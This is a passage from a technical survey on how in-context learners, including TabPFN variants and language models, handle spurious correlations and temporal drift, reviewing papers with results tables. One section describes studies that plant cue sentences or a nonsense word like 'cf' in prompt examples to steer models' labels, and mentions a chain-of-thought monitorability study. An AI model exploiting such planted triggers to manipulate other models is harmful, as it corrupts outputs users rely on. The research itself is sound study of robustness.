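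Adding rows from the same source soon eliminates coincidental associations, but it only makes misleading associations caused by selection or leakage look more reliable.

### Training a transformer on Waterbirds

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether an in-context learner could be trained to resist a shortcut. Their main task was Waterbirds, a standard image dataset in which a model must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, but in their tests the background gave no information about the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

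A frozen image model, DINOv2, turned each image into 768 numbers. A transformer with 80 million parameters then received up to 512 labelled images followed by a query. In each class, 10% of the labelled images had the unusual background, so a full sequence had about 25 images in each of the two minority groups. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained the transformer on two million such sequences, all sampled from the same 4,795 images.

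Ordinary training failed for two reasons. First, the rule linking images to labels was the same in every sequence, so the network could store it in its weights and ignore the context. Worst-group accuracy did not improve with more labelled images; it was 87.0% with four and 84.8% with 512. Second, the training queries came from the same population as the context, so the background gave the right answer nine times out of ten and the network could lower its loss by using the background.

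To make the network use its context, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 numbers, using a new order for each sequence and the same order for every image within it. Because a position no longer had a fixed meaning across sequences, the network had to infer from the labelled images which positions mattered. Worst-group accuracy then rose with context, from 70.9% with four images to 92.6% with 512.

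As a second change, Harutyunyan and colleagues inserted an intermediate query after each labelled image, drawn in equal proportions from the four groups, and computed the loss only on these queries. Half of the queries had a background associated with the wrong bird, so a network that relied on the background did no better than chance. They also modified the attention pattern to hide each query from all the other images, so one pass through the network could produce a separate prediction for every context length.

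On the original Waterbirds, the balanced queries made no difference because DINOv2 mostly represents the bird. A linear classifier could recover the type of bird from the 768 numbers with about 95% accuracy, but the background with only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe. They took a fixed vector as long as the average image representation, added it to the representations of images with one background, and subtracted it from those with the other. The linear classifier could then recover the background perfectly.

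The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 labelled images. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fits a classifier by minimising the average loss over the labelled images. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group, which requires a group label for each image. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar image.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 84.8% | 82.0% |
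| Transformer, shuffled positions | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Transformer, shuffled positions and balanced queries | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| ERM | 88.5% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% |

The balanced queries also helped on unmodified photographs. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the person's sex is the shortcut, they raised worst-group accuracy from 26.0% to 68.5%.

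The comparison with ERM and GroupDRO is slightly uneven, though, because those methods start from scratch with each set of labelled images, while the transformer had already trained on two million sequences from the same dataset. This advantage is visible with short contexts. A context of 16 images should contain only one or two with the unusual background, and many contain none. In those, the bird and the background predict the label equally well, so the context can't show which to trust. With 16 images from Waterbirds-severe, the transformer still reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 1.9% for ERM and 2.8% for GroupDRO, so it must have learned in training which cue to ignore.

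### Unfamiliar shortcuts

Harutyunyan and colleagues suspected the same thing and tested it by changing the task. When they asked the Waterbirds network to predict the background instead of the bird, worst-group accuracy fell to 9.3%. On Waterbirds-severe, which has the same birds but a stronger background signal, the network classified every majority image correctly and every minority image wrongly. On new tasks without a shortcut, it still distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy when given 100 examples.

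They then trained on many different shortcuts. Each task used two species from iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. In 10% of the context images of each species, they overwrote up to 199 of the 768 numbers with numbers from the other species. They did this to half of the query images, so the chosen positions no longer helped. Because the species and positions changed from task to task, the network could not simply memorise one shortcut.

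This worked for similar shortcuts. On species new to the network, its best version, which also received the group of each context image, was 99.1% accurate on minority images, compared with 98.4% for ERM and 99.0% for GroupDRO. It also worked on the original Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy with 256 images was 92.2%, compared with 88.1% for ERM and 89.8% for GroupDRO.

The network fell to 2.3% on Waterbirds-severe, while ERM reached 65.4% and GroupDRO 78.6%. When Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the strength of the added vector, the network continued to work until the vector was about 40% as long as the average image representation. It may have failed because the added vector changed every position, whereas the overwriting changed only a limited set.

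Tabular models may face the same limit. Bouadi and colleagues simulate one family of shortcuts, columns whose link to the label weakens or reverses in the queries. A network trained on these columns may or may not resist other shortcuts, such as a leaked column or a selection effect.

### Planted cues in language model prompts

Most tests of shortcuts in prompts date from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts with four labelled examples. In one test they added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples of one class, then to test texts from the other class. The 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B classified 96% of film reviews correctly without the planted sentence and 62% with it. Adding the sentence only to the examples changed accuracy by a few points, so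 most of the loss came from the link between the sentence and the label. The models picked up the cue even when it appeared in one of eight examples.

A spurious predictor can mislead a model even when the examples contain nothing artificial. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) used a public contest to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The right answer depends on the expected value, the average gain over all possible outcomes. In all ten examples, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones to lose, so the outcome predicts the answer as well as expected value does. The query then breaks this pattern, for example with a man who wins after accepting a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars for a 6% chance of earning 5.

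A run like this could easily arise by accident. If each bet has a 90% chance of turning out as its expected value suggests, the chance that ten randomly chosen examples all fit the pattern is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Every label in such a prompt is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Eight of the 16 examples in each prompt shared a grammatical construction and an answer, and the other eight were ordinary sentence pairs with the opposite answer. For four of the six constructions tested, GPT-4 remained almost equally accurate on both answers, so the link between construction and answer did not mislead it.

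The worst case involved sentences such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted". It doesn't follow that the tourists shouted, but it would if the verb were "knew". When the examples linked this construction to "does not follow", GPT-4 gave the same answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 51%. But without any examples its accuracy was only 58% and it already favored one answer, so the planted link may have added little.

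*DecodingTrust* also tried adding a counterfactual, a near-copy of the query with a small change that reverses the answer. This often helped. On one grammar task, adding a counterfactual to the 16 ordinary examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 87%. But users rarely have a labelled near-copy of each query, and a model could also have scored well by reversing the counterfactual's answer, which was always the opposite of the correct one.

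More recent work has tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated with grades at 0.73, while sleep and stress were much less informative. Without labelled examples, longer reasoning led several models to put more weight on sleep and stress, and Claude Opus 4's errors grew.

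When the prompt included 8 or 16 labelled students, sampled at random from the same population as the queries, every model became more accurate, and longer reasoning stopped doing harm except in o3-mini. The examples corrected a poor assumption the models had brought to the task, the reverse of what happens with a planted cue.

Misleading examples are still hard to study. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used them on Gemma and Llama models and found that both often answered every example in turn before they reached the query. A program that scored only the first line would have scored the answer to an example instead of the answer to the query.

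### Whether larger models are easier to mislead

Tang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, at least as a general rule. The table shows by how many percentage points a planted cue lowered the accuracy of four sizes of OPT. The cue was a sentence in the two review tasks and a word in the third task, which was to extract the name of a film's director.

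| Parameters | Film reviews | Product reviews | Directors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

The largest model lost the most on film reviews but the least on the other two tasks. Tang and colleagues also cite GPT-2, where a planted word lowered the larger version's score by 34 points on average and the smaller version's by 1 point. The smaller version was already at chance, so its small loss is little evidence of robustness.

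McKenzie and colleagues better explain the effect of model size. A small model can neither calculate expected values nor detect the pattern in the outcomes, so it answers at random. A larger model detects the pattern and follows it, which makes it consistently wrong. An even larger model may be able to do the intended calculation. On the hindsight neglect task, the accuracy of many model families fell below chance as the models grew, but Google's PaLM recovered at its largest size and GPT-4 did well.

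*DecodingTrust* found that GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4 in the grammar tests, but that GPT-4 was easier to mislead when the prompt contained a planted nonsense word, "cf". The prompt had 16 negative film reviews, and the eight that contained "cf" were labelled "positive". GPT-4 then labelled 89% of test reviews with "cf" as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. Following "cf" was a reasonable reading of the examples, because it was the only thing that separated the two labels in the prompt, and a model that is good at inferring rules from examples will also be good at inferring unwanted ones.

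Among newer models, larger ones seem to resist misleading cues slightly better. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek and Qwen models with several kinds of misleading cue, including bad examples. Within a family, larger models kept their original answer more often, but the share of answers that switched to the cued option fell only from about 27% to 20%. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

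### A reversed column in TabPFN

TabPFN learns from synthetic data with causal structure. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether this leads it to rely on causes rather than shortcuts. They used four datasets (heart disease, bank customers, the Adult income data and law students) and added a column to each. In the context, the column's values were scattered around 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative cases, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the queries, the values were scattered around −1 for positive cases and still around 0 for negative cases.

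| Accuracy after the reversal | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Adult | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law | 21% | 56% | 19% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, and attribute the anomalous result on the law dataset to its extreme imbalance. The design of the test suggests a simpler explanation. Only the positive cases changed, so a model that relied entirely on the new column would get nearly all of them wrong. About 90% of the law students are positive cases, compared with about a quarter of the people in Adult and a tenth of the bank customers. A model could therefore miss every positive case and still score about 75% on Adult and 90% on the bank data.

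On this reading, TabPFN's result on Adult is not evidence of robustness, and the law result shows heavy reliance on the shortcut. A random forest chooses each split from only some of the columns, which probably limited how much it could depend on the new column.

TabPFN's clearest win is on the heart dataset, but some rows in that dataset presumably repeat, because it contains 303 people and another experiment in the study draws subsets of 500 from it. If copies of the test patients were in the context, TabPFN could have matched them and needed the added column less.

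Liu and colleagues simulated selection by removing 70% of the cases in subgroups that they defined partly by the outcome, such as women who work long hours and are reluctant to report their income. They call this covariate shift, but selection by outcome also changes P(Y | X). If half of a group has the outcome and 70% of those cases are missing, the recorded rate falls from 50% to 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%. On the Adult dataset, TabPFN's accuracy was 81% with the biased sample and 86% with an unbiased sample of the same size, and a random forest's accuracy fell by exactly as much. On the other datasets, TabPFN lost at most one percentage point.

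Fairness changed erratically. One measure was the equalised odds gap, the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. For TabPFN, the biased selection widened this gap from 0.29 to 0.34 on Adult, but narrowed it from 0.49 to 0.33 on the law data and from 0.49 to 0.18 on the bank data. A model can also have a small gap because it does about equally badly for every group. In the test with the reversed column, this gave logistic regression one of the smallest gaps on the heart data, at 0.11.

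### Mixing environments within one task

A context from several environments can expose an unstable cue. Suppose two columns predict a yes-or-no label with balanced classes, and are independent of each other within each class. The stable column agrees with the label in 80% of rows everywhere. The unstable one agrees in 90% of rows at hospital A and in 30% at hospital B. An ideal learner weights each column by its log odds of agreement:

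rows from A only: stable ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, unstable ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

equal numbers from A and B: stable 1.39, unstable ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

With rows from hospital A only, the model follows the unstable column whenever the two columns point to different predictions, and its accuracy at hospital B is 30%. With mixed rows, it follows the stable column in those cases, and accuracy at B rises to 80%.

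*TAFFY* builds such mixtures into its pretraining, partly by intervening on the causal model behind the data. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with values that don't depend on its causes, and a soft intervention gives it a new equation with the same causes. The generator never intervenes on the label. A column caused by the label can therefore lose its link to the label in one environment, while the label still depends on its direct causes in the same way.

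An ablation supports mixing several environments in each task. The model ranked worse on TALENT, a collection of ordinary tables, when each task contained only one of the same simulated environments. Adding the mixtures to a baseline improved its average rank against four other tabular models from 2.40 to 2.17.

This is still weaker than the balanced queries that Harutyunyan and colleagues used. *TAFFY* draws its queries from the same environments as its context, so the network can lower its loss by using an unstable column as far as it helps in the mixture. In the example, that means giving the column a weight of 0.41 rather than zero. *TAFFY*'s benchmarks do not test shifted queries either. If a user's labelled rows all come from hospital A, the network has no contrast between hospitals to use.

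### Adding manipulated copies to the context

Lv and colleagues' method, strategic prior alignment, makes the context resemble gamed queries. It takes some of the labelled rows, calculates how each person would alter their features to get a better score from the current model, and adds the altered copy to the context with the original label. If a borrower with an income of 30,000 defaulted, the context now also contains a defaulter who reports 40,000. This weakens the link between reported income and repayment, much as S-swap weakens the link between an artefact and the label.

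Lv and colleagues tested the method with simulated manipulation of real and synthetic tables. TabPFN's accuracy fell steadily as the share of manipulated queries grew, while the adjusted version was much more stable. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 or so examples. Without manipulation, the method's AUROC on eight ordinary datasets was at most 0.3 points below that of TabPFN-2.5. The method also beat plain TabPFN when the simulated people in the context and those in the queries faced different costs for changing their features.

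The copies keep their original labels, which is right if somebody merely reports a higher income. But if somebody responds to the model by paying off debts and becomes a safer borrower, keeping the label is wrong, and the added rows lead the model to discount a real improvement.

The simulation also assumes that applicants respond to the original model. Once the lender uses the adjusted model, applicants may exaggerate different features in response. The lender could repeat the simulation against the adjusted model, but the published procedure runs it only once.

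## Temporal drift

A hospital's records usually span several years, but its queries are about current patients. If the relation between the features and the label has changed, a context that pools all the records mixes examples that follow different relations. The user can drop the old rows or try to forecast how the relation will change. Both approaches depend on how recent the newest labels are.

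### What a pooled context predicts

Without a date column, a PFN cannot tell old rows from new ones, so with a long context the best prediction it can make for a query x is

p(y | x) = Σ share_m(x) · p_m(y | x)

Here p_m is the rule in period m, and share_m(x) is the fraction of the context rows resembling x that come from that period. In the earlier example, home visits cut the readmission rate on ward B from 80% to 60%. With 1,000 ward B rows from before the change and 250 from after it, the prediction is 76%. It comes within one percentage point of 60% only when the context has at least 19,000 ward B rows from after the change.

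The share of new rows differs between groups of patients. If the hospital only recently began to admit many people over 85, most of the rows for that age group are new, so predictions for those patients are close to the current rule. Younger patients have a larger share of old rows, so predictions for them are further from the current rule.

Averaging can also hide a useful feature. Suppose patients with a positive test result had an 80% risk and the others a 20% risk, until a new laboratory reversed the coding. If the context contains equal numbers of old and new rows, the average risk is 50% for both recorded results.

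A date column lets the model separate the periods, which helps if the context has rows from after the change. But queries usually come later than every labelled row. If the rule is still changing, the model has to extrapolate in time, and ordinary pretraining includes little practice at that.

### How far back to look

Dropping old rows makes the context more current but also smaller. A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose that each label equals a mean μ plus noise with variance σ², and that μ rises by δ with every new row. The user predicts the next label with the average of the last n labels. Those labels are on average (n + 1)/2 rows old, so the prediction is too low by δ(n + 1)/2. Leaving out the noise in the new label itself, the expected squared error is

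error = σ²/n + δ²(n + 1)²/4

The first term is the variance, which falls as the window gets longer, and the second is the squared bias, which rises. Replacing n + 1 by n and setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

n* = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is 27 rows.

| Rows in the window | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
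| 27 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

If a readmission rate near 50% falls by 10 percentage points over 1,000 patients, the formula gives a window of about 370 patients. The best length is not very sensitive to the speed of the drift. If the drift is eight times slower, the window should be only four times as long.

The best window also depends on how common the case is. If only one row in ten resembles the query, the rule changes ten times as much from one relevant row to the next. The best window then contains fewer relevant rows but covers about twice as much time, so a single cut-off date can't suit both common and rare patient types.

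The best window also depends on whether the drift keeps the same direction. If μ moves up or down at random by a typical step τ, the steps partly cancel, and the error is about σ²/n + τ²n/3. The best window is then √3·σ/τ. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, that is 173 rows, compared with 27 for steady drift with the same step size.

Real tabular data seems to drift slowly enough for long windows of past data to help. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) tested the ordinary TabPFN on later periods with three versions of the context. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

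| Context given to TabPFN | Synthetic datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All periods, no dates | 0.467 | 0.668 |
| All periods, with dates | 0.567 | 0.661 |
| Last period only | 0.574 | 0.637 |

On the synthetic datasets, where the drift was stronger, using only examples from the last period worked much better than using an undated pool. On the real datasets, it worked worse, and adding dates to the pool made little difference.

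Forecasting avoids the trade-off if the drift is regular. In the linear case above, a straight line fitted to the last 100 labels has no bias, and its error one step ahead is 0.041, lower than that of the best average. However, its variance is about four times that of an average over the same rows, and it overshoots if the trend stops.

### A rule that changes partway through the prompt

Drift can also be abrupt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied how quickly an in-context learner abandons an old rule after a sudden switch. They trained small GPT-style transformers on two kinds of function with two inputs:

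linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

Each training sequence used a single function. At test time, a prompt held up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones from a new function, and ended with a quadratic query. The labels had no noise, so two quadratic examples were enough to determine w₁ and w₂. When the prompt had no linear examples, the transformers' error was almost zero after slightly more than two quadratic examples.

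Error generally rose with the number of linear examples at the start of the prompt, although a few could reduce it slightly when there were very few quadratic examples. Adding quadratic examples lowered the error, but each one helped less than the one before. A learner that detected the switch could have ignored everything before it, so the extra error comes from the old examples rather than from a lack of new ones.

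The order of training strongly affected how well transformers recovered when the examples in a prompt switched from linear to quadratic functions. Transformers trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. They did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear, because they had partly forgotten linear functions. Their fast recovery may therefore reflect a bias towards quadratic functions more than an ability to detect a switch. Transformers trained on a random mix of both throughout recovered least. After many linear examples, extra quadratic ones barely lowered their error.

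These are small models on artificial tasks, and Rød and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to large language models. But the transformers received the examples in order, an advantage TabPFN lacks. Their training included no switches between rules, and neither does the pretraining of a PFN whose tasks each keep one rule throughout.

### Pretraining on rules that move

Drift-Resilient TabPFN puts the change into the pretraining data. Its program builds each synthetic dataset as follows:

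1. It draws a structural causal model and turns it into a network of simple units. Each unit computes v = h(Σ w·v′, ε) from its inputs v′, their weights w and random noise ε.
2. It draws a series of time periods and the number of rows in each.
3. It picks a few of the causal links to change over time and keeps the others constant.
4. It draws a second random causal model. This one takes the period as input and outputs a shift for every weight on the chosen links. Since one model produces all the shifts, they are often correlated.
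5. For each period, it applies the shifts and generates that period's rows.
6. It cuts the dataset at one point in time. The earlier periods become the context and the later ones the queries.

The network then learns to predict the query labels as usual. Suppose the effect of a feature on the label is 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in four successive periods. Pooling equal numbers of rows from each period gives an estimated effect of 1.25, and using only the last period gives 0.5. A network trained on millions of such sequences can learn to continue the trend and predict an effect near 0 for the fifth period. Because the program places the features, the label and the moving links at random, the same procedure also generates covariate shift and label shift.

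The network needs to know when each row was recorded. An encoding called Time2Vec turns the period c into several numbers, one of them linear and the rest periodic:

ω₀c + φ₀, sin(ω₁c + φ₁), sin(ω₂c + φ₂), …

The network learns ω and φ during pretraining. In an ablation, Time2Vec improved performance only slightly, if at all, so nearly all the gain came from the synthetic data.

Helli and colleagues pretrained Drift-Resilient TabPFN and an ordinary TabPFN on about 31 million datasets each. They tested both on 18 datasets, 8 synthetic and 10 real, using earlier periods as context and later ones as queries. They also tuned three tree-based methods on each dataset. The next table compares Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the strongest baseline on each measure.

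| Datasets | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.832 |
| 8 synthetic | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |

Almost all of the gain in AUROC comes from the synthetic datasets. On the real datasets, the AUROC difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error. Accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) improved on the real datasets, with average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. This pattern would appear if the model mainly tracked changes in class frequencies, which do not affect AUROC.

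The synthetic tests show that the mechanism works. In one, two clusters of points move across each other over time. With four periods as context, Drift-Resilient TabPFN moved its decision boundary for the next three and became less certain the further ahead it predicted. The ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary, even though it had the dates.

### The 2026 retests

Shah and Burghardt (2026), in *NOMADD*, compared Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the ordinary TabPFN on 18 datasets from the same benchmark code, 15 of which they count as real. They used up to five cut-off dates per dataset instead of three, gave both models the dates, and averaged the same number of runs for each. On the 15 real datasets, the average AUROC was 0.802 for Drift-Resilient TabPFN and 0.800 for the ordinary model.

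The two studies cannot have used the same 18 datasets. Helli and colleagues tested on only 10 real datasets, so at least five of the 15 probably come from the eight real datasets they used to tune their model. If anything, that should favour Drift-Resilient TabPFN. The two studies agree, so it is fairly safe to say that its average AUROC advantage on real data is close to zero.

The average combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. In a comparison without dates, Drift-Resilient TabPFN scored 0.944 on a diabetes questionnaire, against 0.898 for the ordinary model, but 0.843 on heart disease, against 0.871. Without dates, its average over the 15 datasets works out to 0.801, so the dates added almost nothing on real data.

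Nguyen and colleagues obtained a worse result on their own 14 datasets. On the shifted queries, the drift-resilient model performed on average 1.4 percentage points worse, and 2.2 points worse on the datasets where the shift was harmful. Every shift that was harmful remained so with this model.

| Study | Datasets | Type of shift | Difference from the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helli and colleagues | 10 real tables | Time | AUROC +0.002 |
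| Shah and Burghardt | 15 real tables | Time | AUROC +0.002 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 14, some made from images | Mixed, much of it unrelated to time | −1.4 points |

The last study tests Drift-Resilient TabPFN on shifts it was not designed to handle. Three of the datasets on which it did measurably worse, PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, consist of images. The shift from photographs to sketches in PACS, for example, does not happen over time, so there is no trend for the model to extrapolate. The result is a reason not to use the model as a general defence against shift, but it is weak evidence about how well the model handles gradual drift.

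*Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, a university monograph by Campos, Rocha and colleagues, is a minor source with more favourable results. The study predicted deaths among Brazilian kidney patients for each year from 2007 to 2015, using windows of 3 to 10 earlier years. With the 10-year window, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had the best average F1 score, at 0.316, compared with 0.247 for the best tree method and 0.221 for TabPFN. In 2015, a change in record-keeping cut the recorded death rate from about 10% to 4.2%. F1 then fell to 0.212 for Drift-Resilient TabPFN and to 0.103 for TabPFN.

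Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, however, with a calibration error of 0.240 against 0.089 for a random forest. The study design probably contributed, because Campos and colleagues balanced deaths and survivors in the context, while deaths made up between 4% and 26% of the test cases. This created a label shift that the prior-ratio correction could have reduced.

### Forecasting the predictions themselves

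NOMADD, the method that Shah and Burghardt propose, looks for a trend in a model's outputs and needs no special pretraining. The first step is to run the model once with all the labelled periods pooled, which gives the anchor g₀, and once with each period m alone as context, which gives g_m. For TabPFN, θ(g) is the list of log-probabilities that the model assigns to the queries. The difference

d_m = θ(g_m) − θ(g₀)

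records how the predictions based on period m depart from the pooled ones. Single periods are small and their predictions noisy, so the method can compress these differences into a few shared trends. It extends each trend h periods into the future:

forecast(h) = ℓ + s/(1 + λ) · (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here ℓ is the fitted level in the last labelled period and s is the slope per period. The setting λ shrinks the slope, and a φ below 1 makes the trend level off. The method then adds a fraction α of the forecast difference to the pooled log-probabilities. It chooses the settings by forecasting the last few labelled periods from the ones before them. If no forecast helps on those periods, it can set α to 0, which leaves the pooled prediction unchanged.

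For example, a patient might have a pooled readmission risk of 70%. Contexts from three successive periods change the log-odds by +0.4, 0 and −0.4 relative to the pooled prediction, so the level and slope are both −0.4. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0, the forecast for the next period is −0.4 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.68. If α is 0.5, the log-odds fall by 0.34 and the predicted risk drops to 62%. Three periods ahead, the predicted risk would be 58%.

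Across all 18 datasets, the forecast raised the average AUROC of TabPFN by 0.005 and that of Drift-Resilient TabPFN by 0.007. These gains come entirely from the three synthetic datasets, where the rule changes on a fixed schedule. On one of them, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.484 with pooling, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.701 with the forecast. On the 15 real datasets, the forecast lowered TabPFN's average by 0.011 and Drift-Resilient TabPFN's by 0.006, but raised XGBoost's by 0.011.

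Noise probably explains much of the loss. Some real datasets have only a few dozen rows per period, too few for TabPFN to predict well from one period and too few to choose the settings reliably. Shah and Burghardt also point out that extrapolating a trend cannot anticipate an abrupt change.

### Contexts that follow a data stream

When labels keep arriving, newly labelled rows can replace older ones in the context. In *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025) kept 1,000 rows as context for the first version of TabPFN. The 750 most recent labelled rows form a short-term memory. Rows that leave it enter a long-term memory of 250 rows. When that is full, the oldest row of the most common class is dropped, so rare classes stay in the context even if none of their cases has appeared lately.

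TabPFN averaged 82.83% accuracy on seven data streams, compared with 78.87% for the best continuously updated ensemble of decision trees. TabPFN's accuracy fell less when the data changed, but the trees could match it during long stable stretches. The comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from using recent rows and how much from TabPFN itself.

The balanced memory can also distort the predicted probabilities. If 10% of the cases in a stream are positive, the 250 balanced rows raise the share of positives in the context to about 20%, so the predicted probabilities will tend to be too high. Accuracy may suffer little, but a user who needs the probabilities would need to correct them.

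Yang and Wu (2026), in *StreamTab*, measured the value of fresh rows more directly. Their task is to predict which pairs in a network will interact next, for example which two users will exchange messages. Each row describes a pair by its history, and the context contains up to 8,192 recent examples of pairs that did or did not interact. They compared a context refreshed every 800 interactions with one fixed at the start of the test period. The query features were up to date in both, so only the age of the labelled examples differed.

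The effect depended on which pairs the model had to reject. The table shows how much refreshing raised average precision, a measure of ranking, over 13 datasets.

| Pairs that did not interact | Median gain | Largest reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.46 points | +2.31 |
| Pairs with an earlier interaction | +0.13 points | −3.78 |
| Pairs that first interacted recently | +0.71 points | +9.47 |

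Refreshing the examples with newer ones usually helped a little, but on two datasets about the United Nations it lowered the score against pairs that had interacted earlier by 3.78 and 3.45 points.

The gains may be small because the features already account for much of the drift. One feature divides the time since a pair's last interaction by the usual gap between its interactions. If everyone starts writing more often, the raw times shrink but this ratio keeps its meaning, so old examples remain valid.

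Yang and Wu also found the trade-off between context size and age. They compared a large, infrequently refreshed context with one a quarter of the size, refreshed eight times as often, at similar running times. On two datasets, the larger context did better against random pairs and pairs that had interacted before, but the smaller one did better by 1.3 to 1.7 points against pairs that had only recently begun to interact.

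### Similar rows with outdated labels

Choosing context rows that resemble the query helps under covariate shift but can fail under drift, because the most similar row may be years old and its label may follow a rule that no longer holds. If three quarters of the ward B patients who resemble the query left hospital before home visits began, a context of similar patients still gives an estimate of 75% instead of 60%.

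Changes in the features can make this worse. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) point out that a column may keep its values while their meaning changes. A salary that was high ten years ago may be average today. A search for rows with the same salary then returns past high earners, who may have repaid their loans much more reliably than average earners do now.

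Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabDivER*, tested retrieval on TabReD, a benchmark of industrial tables in which all training rows are older than the test rows. Their method adds rows to the context one at a time and picks the row with the highest score:

score = λ · similarity to the query − (1 − λ) · redundancy

Redundancy is high if the row resembles one already in the context or comes from a crowded region of the data. The method sets λ separately for each query and does not use dates. The next table shows how the method changed the accuracy of four in-context learners on six TabReD datasets and on OpenML-CC18, a collection of 72 ordinary tables.

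| Model | Change on ordinary tables | Change on TabReD |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v2 | +2.6 points | +0.6 |
| TabICL | +1.7 points | −0.4 |
| TabDPT | +1.5 points | +1.3 |
| LimiX | +1.0 points | −0.2 |

Gu and colleagues attribute TabDPT's gain to a more varied selection of rows, which dilutes outdated labels. TabDPT normally selects the nearest rows, which may be old. TabICL already uses a broad sample of the data, and LimiX has its own selection method, so both had less to gain.

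The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The gain for TabDPT was slightly larger on ordinary tables, where outdated labels should matter less, and nobody measured the age of the selected rows. In the table, this kind of retrieval helped all four models less on TabReD. The two benchmarks contain different datasets, so drift may not be the only reason.

Conventional retrieval models show a similar weakness. Cai and Ye ranked 20 methods on the eight TabReD datasets. Each method was trained separately on each dataset, and none was an in-context learner. TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows, had an average rank of 13.8, compared with 4.4 for the tree method CatBoost. Adding an encoding of the date as an input improved TabR's average rank to 10.1.

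Their own remedy adjusts each feature x according to the date t:

new x = γ(t) · f(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

The function f changes the column's skew, γ rescales the column, and β shifts it. A small network learns all three adjustments, so that a salary can represent its position among salaries from the same period. This improved the average rank of TabM, an ensemble of neural networks, from 7.3 to 3.5, the best of the 20 compared.

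A TabPFN user could imitate it by standardising each column within its period before building the context, but the evidence that this helps is weak. NOMADD includes a similar optional step, which shifts later data to match the mean and covariance of the training periods, and it was never selected in validation for either TabPFN model. The step can also remove useful information. A given body temperature, for example, means the same thing every year, so a rise in the average during an epidemic should raise the predicted risk.

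### Labels that arrive late

In the hospital table, nobody can know a patient's label until 30 days after discharge. Banks may wait weeks to learn which transactions were fraudulent. So the newest labelled row is already old when the query arrives.

For a moving window, a delay of L rows adds L to the average age of the labels, so in the linear example the error becomes

error = σ²/n + δ²(L + (n + 1)/2)²

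With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, a delay of 100 rows shrinks the best window from 27 rows to 10 and raises the lowest possible error from 0.057 to 1.21. Most of that error is bias from the delay, which changing the window cannot remove. If the mean instead drifts at random, the delay adds Lτ² to the error for every window length, so the best length does not change.

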